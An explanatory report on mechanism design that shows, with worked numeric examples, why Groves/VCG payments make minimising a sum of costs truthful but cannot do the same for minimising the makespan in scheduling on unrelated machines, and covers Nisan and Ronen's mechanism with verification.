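# Why VCG payments can minimise a sum of costs exactly but not a maximum cost

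## Private costs, payments and two ways to judge an outcome

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for a joint decision when the people involved know things the rule-writer does not. A government that wants to know whether a bridge is worth building has to ask the citizens, who may exaggerate. A firm that buys a service has to ask the suppliers what it costs them, and they may exaggerate too. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule that everyone knows beforehand turns the messages into an outcome.

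Many mechanisms use money to get honest answers. If the designer wants the outcome with the smallest total cost, VCG payments, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, make honesty the best strategy for everyone. If the designer instead wants to minimise the largest individual cost, no payments can do this in general while keeping honesty everyone's best strategy. The problem of handing out work illustrates both facts.

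### The buyer and the machine owners

A buyer has $m$ tasks to assign among $n$ machines, each with a different owner. The tasks could be computing jobs, for example, and the machines other people's servers. Machine $i$ needs time $t_{ij}$ for task $j$. A machine may be fast at one task and slow at another, and the times need not follow any pattern across machines, so computer scientists call this model scheduling on *unrelated machines*. An hour of machine time costs its owner one unit of money, so times and payments can be compared directly.

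Each owner is an *agent*, a self-interested participant with private information. That information is the agent's *type*, here the list $t_i = (t_{i1}, \ldots, t_{im})$ of true processing times. The buyer never sees the types. It sees only *reports*, lists $b_i$ that the owners submit and that may be false. A *mechanism* is a rule with two parts. One part turns the reports into an allocation, giving machine $i$ a set of tasks $A_i(b)$, and the other sets a payment $P_i(b)$ to each owner. The owner's *utility* is the payment minus the true cost of the work:

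$$u_i = P_i(b) - \sum_{j \in A_i(b)} t_{ij}.$$

Economists call this form quasilinear. It assumes that each owner cares only about its own hours and money, not about the load on other machines or the date the buyer's project ends. A lie can be profitable because the payment depends on what the owners report, while an owner's cost depends on its true hours.

A small example will serve throughout. There are two tasks, A and B, and two machines.

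| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine 2 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the buyer gives each task to whichever owner reports the lower time and pays that owner the time it reported. If both owners are honest, owner 1 gets both tasks, receives 20, spends 20 and makes no profit. If it had reported 10.9 for each task, it would still have won both and received 21.8, a profit of 1.8. So owner 1 reports more than its true time, by an amount that depends on what it expects owner 2 to report. If it guesses badly and reports 11.5, both tasks go to the slower machine. Paying nothing is worse, since each owner then reports enormous times, hoping the work goes to someone else.

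### What truthfulness demands

A mechanism is *truthful* if no owner can ever gain by lying. Write $b_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except owner $i$. Then for every owner $i$, every true type $t_i$, every false report $b_i$ and every possible $b_{-i}$,

$$P_i(t_i, b_{-i}) - t_i\big(A_i(t_i, b_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; P_i(b_i, b_{-i}) - t_i\big(A_i(b_i, b_{-i})\big),$$

where $t_i(S)$ is the true time machine $i$ needs for the set of tasks $S$. The true type $t_i$ appears as the cost on both sides, because lying changes which tasks the owner gets and what it receives, but not how long the tasks take.

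The condition has to hold whatever the other owners report, even if they report nonsense, so an owner doesn't need to guess about its rivals. Game theorists then call truth-telling a *dominant strategy*, and they often call a truthful mechanism "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".

This is a strict standard, and economists often use a weaker one. They assume that everybody knows the probability distribution of types, and require only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average when the others are honest too. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, a survey of the field by one of its founders, Nisan (2014) says computer scientists choose the stricter standard because they tend to distrust anyone's ability to write down the right distribution, and prefer guarantees that hold in the worst case. The drawback is that some goals that are impossible under the strict standard may be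 achievable under the looser one.

The buyer could also time the machines and pay afterwards, so that the payment may depend on how long each task actually took. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, studied this variant as "mechanisms with verification" and found a truthful mechanism that always finishes the project as early as possible, even though owners can still run tasks slowly. The rest of the theory below concerns the basic model, in which payments depend only on reports.

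### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, if any mechanism reaches a given outcome when the participants play dominant strategies, then a truthful mechanism that asks owners for their types and pays them by formula reaches the same outcome with the same payments. So a proof that no payment scheme can reach a goal in dominant strategies only has to rule out truthful mechanisms of this kind. It doesn't have to separately rule out haggling over several rounds, auctions with a falling price, or protocols nobody has thought of yet.

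Suppose the buyer runs a falling-price auction for task A alone, starting the price at 20 and lowering it steadily. Either owner may quit at any moment, and the other then does the task at the current price. Owner 1 does best to stay until the price reaches its true cost of 10, because it could miss a profit by quitting sooner or have to work at a loss by staying longer. For the same reason, owner 2 quits at 11, so owner 1 does the task for 11. Now suppose each owner instead tells a clerk its cost, and the clerk plays the auction on the owner's behalf, quitting at the stated cost. Neither owner has any reason to misstate its cost, because a clerk who knows the true cost will do exactly what the owner would have done.

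The general proof is the clerk argument in symbols. Take any mechanism in which each owner $i$ chooses some action, and suppose an owner of type $t_i$ has a dominant action $s_i(t_i)$. Build a new mechanism that asks for types, converts each report $b_i$ into the action $s_i(b_i)$, and then applies the old rules for tasks and payments. An owner of true type $t_i$ who reports $b_i$ in the new mechanism gets exactly what it would have got by playing $s_i(b_i)$ in the old one. But $s_i(t_i)$ was dominant for type $t_i$, so against any actions of the others it did at least as well as $s_i(b_i)$. Reporting $t_i$ is therefore at least as good as reporting $b_i$. When everyone is honest, the new mechanism reproduces the old outcome. ∎

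Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others soon extended it to settings with probabilities. It is used mainly to prove impossibility results. The Nobel text gives the example of a piano owner and a possible buyer, neither of whom knows what the piano is worth to the other. Economists showed that no truthful direct mechanism with voluntary participation produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the piano more than the owner does. The principle extends this result to every form of bargaining.

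Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that mechanisms with several rounds can still be useful because participants may have to communicate much less, and Nisan and Ronen warn that the revelation principle fails when messages carry a cost. Truth-telling may also be only one of several dominant strategies. The question here is whether any payments could bring about a given allocation when reports are free. None of these points affects the answer, so the rest of the report needs to consider only truthful direct mechanisms.

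### Smallest sum, smallest maximum

The buyer still has to choose an objective. A machine's *load* is the total time it spends on its tasks. The *min-sum* objective, which economists also call utilitarian, is to minimise the sum of the loads, which is the total machine time the project uses. The *min-max* objective is to minimise the largest load. If the machines all start together, the largest load is the time until the last one finishes, which is how long the buyer waits. Schedulers call this the *makespan*.

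Money appears in neither objective. The buyer uses payments purely to get honest reports and is not trying to spend as little as possible.

With two tasks and two machines there are only four allocations to compare:

| Allocation | Load on machine 1 | Load on machine 2 | Sum | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B on machine 1 | 20 | 0 | **20** | 20 |
| A on machine 1, B on machine 2 | 10 | 11 | 21 | **11** |
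| B on machine 1, A on machine 2 | 10 | 11 | 21 | **11** |
| A and B on machine 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The sum is smallest when machine 1 does both tasks, and the maximum is smallest when each machine does one. Splitting the tasks uses one more hour of machine time in total but finishes them in 11 hours instead of 20.

To minimise the sum, a buyer can consider each task separately and give it to the fastest machine. To minimise the makespan, the buyer has to consider the tasks together. If task A is on machine 1, task B should go to machine 2, even though machine 2 is slower for B. If A is on machine 2, B should go to machine 1. Whether owner 1 should get B therefore depends on the times for A as well as the times for B, and the buyer has to learn all of these from the owners.

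### Exact and approximate mechanisms

A mechanism is *exact* for an objective if it is truthful and picks an optimal allocation on every input, meaning every possible table of processing times. Suppose a buyer always gives A to machine 1 and B to machine 2 and pays nothing. This mechanism is truthful, because no report changes anything, and it finds the best makespan in the running example, 11. It is not exact, though, because it fails on other inputs. If machine 2 needed 1,000 hours for B and the other times stayed the same, the best makespan would still be 11, with B on machine 1 and A on machine 2, but the fixed rule would take 1,000.

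The natural measure of an inexact mechanism is its *approximation ratio*, which is the makespan it produces divided by the best possible makespan, taken at the worst input. An exact mechanism has ratio 1. The fixed rule has no finite ratio, because the 1,000 could be made arbitrarily large. Choosing the smallest sum in the running example gives $20/11 \approx 1.82$, so that rule's ratio is at least $20/11$, and other inputs may give a larger value. When the best makespan is zero, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio as 1 if the mechanism also achieves zero and infinite if it does not.

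Scheduling is computationally hard even when all the times are public. With 10 machines and 30 tasks there are $10^{30}$ allocations, and guaranteeing a makespan within any fixed factor below 3/2 of the best is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. A fast algorithm that stays within a factor of 2 has existed since 1987. To separate this difficulty from the incentive problem, theorists give the buyer unlimited computing power. For example, *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) places no limit on the time it takes to compute the allocation or the payments. A buyer with that much power who also knew the true times could find the best schedule, so any shortfall of a truthful mechanism in this model arises because the owners hold the information.

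In combinatorial auctions, bidders compete for bundles of goods, and the goal is usually to maximise total value, which is a sum. VCG payments achieve this if the auctioneer can use exponential time for the computation. But according to *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture for submodular valuations* (2019), no truthful mechanism minimises the makespan on every input, however long it runs.

### Where the problem came from

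The scheduling problem is old, but Nisan and Ronen (1999) first posed it as a problem about incentives, in the computer science conference paper *Algorithmic mechanism design*. Designers of algorithms had mostly assumed that a computer either follows instructions or is faulty. Nisan and Ronen argued that a computer on the internet will do whatever suits its owner, and one of their motivating cases was sharing out computing jobs among machines that different parties own.

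In "Algorithmic Mechanism Design", Nisan and Ronen tried the existing theory on several problems. The theory could find the cheapest route through a network where each link has its own owner with a private cost, because the length of a route is the sum of its owners' costs. Their main subject was task scheduling because, in the words of the journal version, "the standard mechanism design tools do not suffice" for it. They also conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism for scheduling can have an approximation ratio below $n$, the number of machines, which Christodoulou and colleagues have since proved. The paper gave the field its name and shared the 2012 Gödel Prize, a theoretical computer science award.

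Researchers still use the problem as their test case. In *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) give two reasons it is hard. Each owner's private information is a list of numbers, and the objective is a maximum, while VCG payments are designed for a sum.

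## How VCG payments make the smallest sum exactly achievable

When the buyer paid each owner the time it had reported, owner 1 profited from overstating its times because its report set its pay. Groves's payment to each owner depends instead on the costs the other owners report, so an owner's report affects that owner only through the allocation it leads to.

### The Groves payment

Suppose the buyer wants the smallest total machine time. The total is owner $i$'s cost plus everyone else's cost. Owner $i$ bears the first part already, since its own cost enters its utility with a minus sign. If the payment also contains everyone else's cost with a minus sign, owner $i$'s utility falls by one unit whenever the total rises by one unit. The buyer doesn't know what the others' true costs are, so it uses their reports:

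$$P_i(b) = h_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\big(A_j(b)\big).$$

Here $b_j(S)$ is the time owner $j$ reports for the set of tasks $S$, and $h_i$ is any function of the other owners' reports. Subtracting owner $i$'s true cost gives its utility:

$$u_i = h_i(b_{-i}) - \Big[\, t_i\big(A_i(b)\big) + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\big(A_j(b)\big) \Big].$$

The bracket is the total cost of the allocation, computed from owner $i$'s true times and the others' reported times. Owner $i$ cannot change $h_i$, so it prefers whichever allocation makes the bracket smallest. If owner $i$ reports honestly, the buyer picks that allocation.

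The full proof takes only a few more lines. Fix an owner $i$, its true type $t_i$ and any reports $b_{-i}$ from the others. For an allocation $a$ that gives owner $j$ the tasks $a_j$, let

$$C(a) = t_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j(a_j).$$

If owner $i$ reports $t_i$, the buyer minimises $C$ over all allocations and arrives at some $a^*$. If owner $i$ reports something else, the buyer minimises a different function and arrives at some $a'$, which may or may not be the same allocation. Since $a^*$ minimises $C$, we have $C(a^*) \le C(a')$, and therefore $h_i(b_{-i}) - C(a^*) \ge h_i(b_{-i}) - C(a')$. Honesty is at least as good as the lie. ∎

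The proof holds even if the other owners lie. If owner 2 lies, $C$ no longer measures the real total cost, but the buyer still minimises $C$, so owner 1 still does best by telling the truth. The proof also applies beyond tasks and machines, to any finite list of outcomes and any cost or benefit that each agent attaches to each outcome.

The idea came from a question about firms. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a conglomerate whose head coordinates semi-autonomous divisions and relies on their managers' reports. Each division keeps its own profit and receives a payment equal to the profit the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a constant, so each manager in effect maximises the profit of the whole firm. Ordinary profit-sharing would also align the managers, but one manager's bad decisions would then cut everybody's pay. Groves proved that honesty is an equilibrium,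 meaning that it is best for each manager if the others are honest. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Loeb with the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy, and notes that Clarke had proved it earlier for agents whose private information is one number.

### Clarke's choice of the free term

Any $h_i$ keeps the mechanism truthful, but most choices would be useless in practice. In the running example, machine 1 needs 10 hours for each task and machine 2 needs 11, so machine 1 gets both tasks. If $h_i = 0$, owner 1 receives nothing for 20 hours of work, and owner 2, whose machine gets no tasks, has to pay 20, the cost that owner 1 reports. Both owners end up with a utility of $-20$, which is minus the total cost. This aligns their interests with the buyer's, but neither of them would take part.

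Clarke's version sets $h_i$ so that each agent's payment reflects the difference its presence makes to the others. Nisan points out that the usual formula, which takes the best outcome for the others among *all* outcomes, suits auctions and needs changing when agents have costs. With tasks to hand out, the best outcome for everyone except owner 1 is that owner 1 does all the work, so the formula gives $h_1 = 0$ again. The version for costs takes the smallest total the others could achieve if owner $i$ were absent:

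$$h_i(b_{-i}) = \min_{a \,:\, a_i = \emptyset} \; \sum_{j \ne i} b_j(a_j).$$

If owner $i$ is honest, its utility is then the amount by which its presence lowers the smallest total cost. This can't be negative, because every allocation that leaves owner $i$ idle is still available when owner $i$ takes part. So honest owners never lose money.

In the running example, the others' total cost would be 22 without machine 1 and is 0 with it, so owner 1 receives 22, spends 20 and earns 2. Owner 1's cost is 20 with or without machine 2, so owner 2 receives $20 - 20 = 0$.

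These payments can also be calculated one task at a time. The allocation with the smallest total time gives each task to the fastest machine, so removing machine $i$ affects only the tasks it was doing, each of which goes to the next fastest machine. Owner $i$ therefore receives, for each of its tasks, the lowest time that any other owner reported for that task, which is 11 for A and 11 for B. Nisan and Ronen call this the MinWork mechanism and note that it amounts to a separate Vickrey auction for each task, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid.

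The table shows what happens when one owner changes its report and the other stays honest.

| Report (time for A, time for B) | Tasks won | Payment | True cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1: 10, 10 (true) | A and B | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Owner 1: 10.9, 10.9 | A and B | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Owner 1: 10, 12 | A | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Owner 1: 11.5, 11.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner 2: 11, 11 (true) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
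| Owner 2: 9, 9 | A and B | 20 | 22 | −2 |

Overstating its time as 10.9 hours per task raised owner 1's profit when the buyer paid the reported times, but it gains nothing under VCG payments. If machine 2 had needed 10.5 hours per task, owner 1 would have lost both tasks and a profit of 1 by overstating. Owner 2 can win the tasks by understating its times, but it then receives 20 for 22 hours of work. Nisan and Ronen use this sort of argument to show that truth-telling is the only dominant strategy in MinWork.

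The guarantee applies only to an owner acting alone. If owner 2 reported 20 for each task, it would lose nothing and owner 1 would receive 40, so the two could agree on this in advance and share the extra 18.

### Buying a path through a network

The same construction solves problems in which the agents' costs interact more than they do in task-by-task auctions. One is the cheapest-route problem, where a buyer sends a message from $x$ to $y$ and each link $e$ has its own owner with a private cost. Nisan and Ronen give the payment to a link on the cheapest path as a difference of two path lengths, both worked out from the reports:

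$$P_e = d_{e=\infty} - d_{e=0}.$$

The first term, Clarke's $h_e$, is the length of the shortest path that avoids $e$, which is the cost to the others if $e$ were absent. The second term is the length of the shortest path when $e$ costs nothing, which equals the total cost of the other links on the chosen path. Links off the path receive nothing. For every $e$, the network must contain a path that avoids $e$, or the first term would be infinite.

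Say the network has two routes from $x$ to $y$. One consists of link $a$, which costs 2, followed by link $b$, which costs 3. The other is a single link $c$, which costs 9. The buyer chooses $a$ and $b$. Owner $a$ receives $9 - 3 = 6$ and owner $b$ receives $9 - 2 = 7$, so each makes a profit of 4, which is the difference in cost between the two routes. Owner $a$'s payment of 6 is the highest cost it could have reported while staying on the cheapest route.

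The buyer pays 13 for a path that costs 5, even though the alternative would have cost only 9. The overpayment grows on long routes, because the buyer pays the gap between the two routes' costs once for every link. With 100 links costing 1 each and a separate rival route costing 110, each link receives $110 - 99 = 11$ and the buyer pays 1,100 for a path that costs 100. Archer and Tardos note in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* that the payment can be of the order of $n$ times the cost of the path, even when another path of similar cost exists. The mechanism still finds the cheapest path every time, but it doesn't guarantee that the total payment will be low.

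### Weights and surcharges

The buyer can also minimise a weighted sum. It may prefer to spare some owners' machines, or it may dislike some allocations for reasons of its own. Let $w_i > 0$ be a weight for each owner and let $c(a)$ be a surcharge on each allocation, both fixed before anyone reports. The buyer picks the allocation that minimises $\sum_i w_i\, b_i(a_i) + c(a)$ and pays

$$P_i(b) = h_i(b_{-i}) - \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, b_j\big(A_j(b)\big) + c\big(A(b)\big)\Big].$$

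Owner $i$'s utility is now $h_i$ minus $1/w_i$ times the weighted total. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which allocation is best, so the same proof applies. Economists call such a rule an *affine maximizer*, because it maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values (here, negative costs) plus a constant for each outcome.

With $w_1 = 1.2$ and $w_2 = 1$, machine 1's times in the running example count as 12 per task, so machine 2 gets both tasks. Without machine 2 the weighted total would be 24, so owner 2 receives 24 for 22 hours of work.

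Suppose the buyer adds a surcharge of 2 to the total of any allocation that puts both tasks on one machine. The totals are then $20 + 2 = 22$ if machine 1 does everything, 24 if machine 2 does everything, and 21 for either split. The buyer splits the tasks, and the project finishes in 11 hours, the best possible makespan. If A goes to machine 1, the owners of machines 1 and 2 receive 13 and 12 respectively, and honesty is still a dominant strategy.

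But the surcharge stays at 2 whatever the owners report. If machine 1 needed 100 hours per task and machine 2 needed 110, the weighted total would be 202 for giving machine 1 both tasks and 210 for splitting them. Machine 1 would therefore do both, and the project would take 200 hours when 110 were possible. Roberts' theorem answers whether any truthful mechanism can do better than these weighted sums when agents have unrestricted preferences.

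### No other payments will do

To reduce VCG payments and still reach the smallest sum, a buyer can change only $h_i$. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the mechanisms that have dominant strategies and reach efficient outcomes are exactly the ones Groves proposed.

Their proof relied on agents being able to have almost any preferences, but a machine owner's costs must add up across tasks and can't depend on what other machines do. Holmström showed that other payments still don't work, even though there are fewer possible lies to guard against, as long as the set of possible types is convex, or more generally if one can move smoothly from any type to any other without leaving the set. Lists of processing times form a convex set, since the average of two such lists is another such list.

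Suppose there is one task, owner 2 reports a cost of 11, and the buyer gives the task to the owner with the lower report. Owner 1 then wins with any report below 11. If winning paid 10.4 more than losing, and owner 1's true cost were 10.9, it would win by reporting honestly but do better by overreporting and losing. If winning paid 11.4 more, and its true cost were 11.2, it would do better by underreporting to win. Only a difference of exactly 11 removes both incentives to lie.

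Nisan's proof extends this to any number of outcomes. Fix the other owners' reports. The payment to owner $i$ can then depend only on which tasks it gets, because if two reports led to the same tasks with different payments, the owner would always send the better-paid one. Write $P(S)$ for the payment that goes with the set $S$. Now take two types $t$ and $t'$ that lie very close together, where the allocation rule gives $S$ to an owner of type $t$ and $S'$ to an owner of type $t'$. Neither may gain by imitating the other, so

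$$t'(S') - t'(S) \;\le\; P(S') - P(S) \;\le\; t(S') - t(S).$$

As $t$ and $t'$ approach each other, the two bounds in this inequality converge to the same value, so the allocation rule alone determines the difference in price between $S$ and $S'$. When the possible types form one connected region, a chain of such neighbouring sets links any two sets the owner might get. The rule therefore fixes all the price differences, leaving only one free constant, $h_i(b_{-i})$, for each $b_{-i}$.

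The condition on types matters. If everyone knew that costs were whole numbers and ties went to owner 2, the buyer could pay owner 1 only 10.4 for the task when owner 2 reports 11. This would work because owner 1 could not have a cost such as 10.9, which 10.4 would not cover. Holmström also gives an example with a continuous range of types in which a non-Groves payment works because one agent's preferences have a kink.

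The theorem applies to scheduling because times can be any non-negative numbers. Any truthful mechanism that always minimises the sum and pays nothing to an owner without tasks must therefore pay owner 1 exactly 22 in the running example. Holmström regarded the result as bad news because it means that assuming a little more about preferences cannot repair the defects of Groves payments, notably that the transfers need not sum to zero.

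### What the construction needs

The derivation worked because the buyer's sum included owner $i$'s own cost, and the payment supplied the other terms. The proof fails if the buyer instead minimises a sum of something the owners don't bear, such as the finishing times of individual tasks, because the payment and the owner's cost together no longer make up the objective.

The buyer must also find the true minimum, which is easy for total machine time. In a combinatorial auction, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so a buyer might use a fast approximate algorithm instead. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, found that applying the same payment formula to the output of such an algorithm almost never preserves truthfulness.

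Their simplest example is a Vickrey auction in which the algorithm wrongly picks the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins and pays \$1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but then Bob would want to bid below Alice, so nobody has a dominant strategy.

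For a wide class of cost-minimisation problems, including the shortest path, they prove that a truthful mechanism with Groves payments is either exactly optimal or, on some inputs, arbitrarily bad. The running example illustrates the argument. Suppose an algorithm splits the two tasks, at a total cost of 21 instead of 20, and the buyer uses Groves payments with it. Owner 2's utility is $h_2 - 21$. If owner 2 instead reports a million hours for each task and the algorithm responds by giving both tasks to machine 1, owner 2's utility rises to $h_2 - 20$, so owner 2 gains by lying. For the mechanism to be truthful, the algorithm must keep giving machine 2 at least one task however large owner 2's reports are, and the total then exceeds a million when 20 was possible. The general proof raises the agents' reports one after another in the same way.

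One kind of shortcut keeps the mechanism truthful. The buyer can fix a list of allocations in advance and find the exact minimum over that list, because the original proof then applies to the shorter list. For instance, the list could contain only the allocations that give all the tasks to a single machine. This rule is truthful, but it performs as badly as the theorem predicts. If machine 1 needs 1 hour for A and 1,000 for B while machine 2 needs 1,000 for A and 1 for B, the rule takes 1,001 hours for work that could be done in 2. In combinatorial auctions the restriction does less damage in the worst case. Selling everything as one bundle to the highest bidder secures at least $1/n$ of the best total value with $n$ bidders. But Nisan and Ronen prove that every truthful mechanism of this type that isn't optimal will sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

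Under Groves payments, an agent's utility is $h_i$ minus the total cost even when the algorithm is poor, so the only reason to lie is to steer the algorithm towards a better allocation. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism builds on this. Agents report their types and may also submit an *appeal*, which suggests different inputs on which to run the algorithm. The mechanism keeps the best allocation found, judged by the reported types. An agent who knows of a profitable lie can put it in the appeal and report its type honestly.

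## What goes wrong when VCG payments are aimed at the maximum

Suppose the buyer now wants all the tasks finished as early as possible. In the running example, machine 1 needs 10 hours for each task and machine 2 needs 11, so the shortest schedule gives each machine one task and takes 11 hours. Owner 1 can profit from lying whether the buyer keeps the Groves payments and changes only the allocation rule, or rewrites the payments with the makespan in place of the sum.

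### Keeping the Groves payments

The buyer picks the allocation with the smallest reported makespan and pays owner 1 an amount $h$ that owner 1 cannot affect, minus the hours owner 2 reports for its own tasks. If both owners report honestly, each machine does one task. Owner 1 receives $h - 11$, spends 10 and ends with $h - 21$.

If owner 1 instead reports 5 hours for each task, the buyer believes that machine 1 could do both in 10 hours, while a split would take 11, so it gives machine 1 both tasks. Machine 2 is idle, so the buyer subtracts nothing from $h$. Owner 1 spends 20 hours and ends with $h - 20$, which is 1 more than it would get by reporting honestly. The project takes 20 hours instead of 11.

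The min-max rule fails here for the same reason that Groves payments could not keep the approximate algorithms truthful. Owner 1 still wants the smallest total machine time, which is 20, but the buyer has chosen an allocation with a total of 21.

### Charging each owner for the makespan

The other idea is to give owner 1 a stake in the makespan itself. The buyer reimburses the cost owner 1 reports and subtracts the reported makespan:

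$$P_1(b) = h + b_1\big(A_1(b)\big) - \max_j b_j\big(A_j(b)\big).$$

If owners always reported truthfully, owner 1's utility would be $h$ minus the makespan, which is exactly the buyer's objective. But owner 1 can report 11 hours per task, which raises the reimbursement from 10 to 11 without changing the allocation or the makespan of 11.

| Payment rule | Owner 1's report | Machine 1's tasks | Payment | True cost | Utility | Actual makespan |
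|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | 10, 10 (true) | A | $h-11$ | 10 | $h-21$ | 11 |
| Groves | 5, 5 | A and B | $h$ | 20 | $h-20$ | 20 |
| Reported cost minus makespan | 10, 10 (true) | A | $h-1$ | 10 | $h-11$ | 11 |
| Reported cost minus makespan | 11, 11 | A | $h$ | 10 | $h-10$ | 11 |

Overstating pays only up to 11. Beyond that, machine 1 appears to finish last, so the reimbursement and the makespan rise together and cancel.

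This lie doesn't harm the schedule here, but it can on other inputs. If machine 1 needed only 3 hours per task, the best schedule would give it both tasks and finish in 6 hours, and an honest owner 1 would end with $h - 6$. If owner 1 instead reported 11 hours per task, machine 1 would get only one task. Owner 1 would receive $h + 11 - 11 = h$ and, after 3 hours of work, end with $h - 3$. The project would take 11 hours because machine 2 would do the other task.

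### Why the owner's cost cancels from a sum but not from a maximum

Both attempts try to make owner $i$'s utility equal to a constant minus the buyer's objective. Let $G$ be the objective at the chosen allocation, worked out from owner $i$'s true times and the other owners' reports. Utility is payment minus true cost, so the payment has to be

$$P_i = h_i(b_{-i}) + t_i(A_i) - G.$$

The buyer doesn't know the true cost $t_i(A_i)$. When $G$ is the sum of the loads, it contains $t_i(A_i)$ as one of its terms, and the two copies cancel:

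$$P_i = h_i(b_{-i}) + t_i(A_i) - \Big[t_i(A_i) + \sum_{j\ne i} b_j(A_j)\Big] = h_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j(A_j).$$

This is the Groves payment, and the buyer can compute it without knowing anything about owner $i$'s costs beyond the allocation they led to.

When $G$ is the makespan, let $L$ be the largest load among the other machines. Then

$$P_i = h_i(b_{-i}) + t_i(A_i) - \max\big(t_i(A_i),\, L\big) = h_i(b_{-i}) - \max\big(0,\; L - t_i(A_i)\big).$$

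If machine $i$ finishes last, its cost still cancels and the payment is $h_i$. If another machine finishes last, machine $i$'s owner has to pay for the gap between the two finishing times, which depends on the owner's true cost.

The buyer cannot use owner 1's report to calculate the payment that would align their interests. Suppose machine 1 needs $c$ hours for each of the two tasks and machine 2 needs 11. The shortest schedule gives each machine one task for every $c$ between 5.5 and 22. The aligning payment to owner 1 is $h - 5$ if $c = 6$ and $h - 1$ if $c = 10$. But an owner whose true time is 6 could report 10, get the same task and collect the higher payment. A truthful mechanism has to offer the same price for that task whatever $c$ is, and no single price equals the aligning payment for both values of $c$.

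This rules out payments that make each owner's utility match the buyer's objective. Other mechanisms can also be truthful, such as a fixed allocation with no payments, so we need a separate proof that every other payment rule fails too.

### Paying after the work is done

The missing number is only the time that machine $i$ needs for the tasks it gets. In Nisan and Ronen's model with verification, the buyer can see this time because it pays only after the work is done and timed. An owner can now misbehave by reporting false times or by running its tasks slowly, but it cannot run a task faster than its true time.

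Write $\tilde t_j$ for the measured time of task $j$. Nisan and Ronen's compensation-and-bonus mechanism picks the allocation with the smallest reported makespan and pays

$$P_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in A_i(b)} \tilde t_j}_{\text{compensation}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max\Big(\sum_{j \in A_i(b)} \tilde t_j,\;\; \max_{l \ne i} b_l\big(A_l(b)\big)\Big)}_{\text{corrected makespan}}.$$

The compensation equals owner $i$'s actual cost, so the owner's utility equals its bonus. The bonus is the negative of the makespan, computed from owner $i$'s measured load and the other owners' reported loads.

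The proof has two steps. Whatever the allocation, running a task slowly can only lengthen the corrected makespan, so owner $i$ may as well run its tasks at full speed. Its utility is then $-M(a)$, where $a$ is the chosen allocation and

$$M(a) = \max\Big(t_i(a_i),\; \max_{l \ne i} b_l(a_l)\Big).$$

If owner $i$ reports honestly, $M$ is the function the buyer minimises. If it lies, the buyer minimises some other function and arrives at an allocation $a'$ whose $M(a')$ is at least as large. ∎

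So reporting honestly and working at full speed is a dominant strategy, and when everyone follows it the project finishes as early as possible. Nisan and Ronen add that it is the only dominant strategy, because any other behaviour lengthens the makespan in some cases.

Their own example has three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Machine 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

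The best schedule gives tasks 1 and 3 to machine 1, which takes 55 hours, and task 2 to machine 2, which takes 60. The makespan is 60, so each honest owner's bonus is $-60$. Owner 1 might try to shed task 3, grab task 2 or work slowly:

| Owner 1's behaviour | Tasks done | Compensation | Bonus = utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, full speed | 1 and 3 | 55 | −60 |
| Reports 200 for task 3 | 1 and 2 | 40 | −100 |
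| Reports 4 for task 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 85 | −85 |
| Honest report, takes 100 hours | 1 and 3 | 100 | −100 |

When owner 1 reports 4 hours for task 2, the buyer expects machine 1 to finish everything in 59 hours, slightly less than the 60 hours the best schedule takes. Machine 1 actually takes 85 hours, and the bonus is based on that actual time.

The bonus uses the other owners' reported times because, with measured times, honesty would be best only when the other owners were also honest. Suppose that in the running example owner 2 falsely reports 1 hour per task. The buyer gives machine 2 both tasks, which take it 22 hours. If owner 1's bonus depended on those 22 measured hours, owner 1 would do better to report 0.4 hours per task, take both tasks and finish in 20 hours. With reported times, owner 1's bonus is $-2$ when it is honest and $-20$ when it takes both tasks.

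### Making owners willing to take part

A bonus of $-60$ would keep owners away, but the buyer can add any term that the owner cannot affect, as Clarke did. Nisan and Ronen add the best makespan the other machines could achieve alone. Each honest owner's profit then equals the hours its machine saves the project, which is never negative. In the running example, the project would take 22 hours without machine 1 and 20 without machine 2, so the owners' profits are 11 and 9. The buyer pays $10 + 11 = 21$ to owner 1 and $11 + 9 = 20$ to owner 2.

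The buyer can also make these profits as small as it likes. The owner's whole utility is its bonus, so any strictly increasing function of the bonus ranks its options in the same order. Paying 1% of each contribution, for instance, would cost the buyer 21.20 for 21 hours of work. Nisan and Ronen use this to handle a limited budget. For any budget $b$ and any extra amount $h > 0$, they give a truthful mechanism that spends at most $b + h$. Its makespan is never longer than that of any mechanism that stays within $b$ and never leaves an honest owner with a loss.

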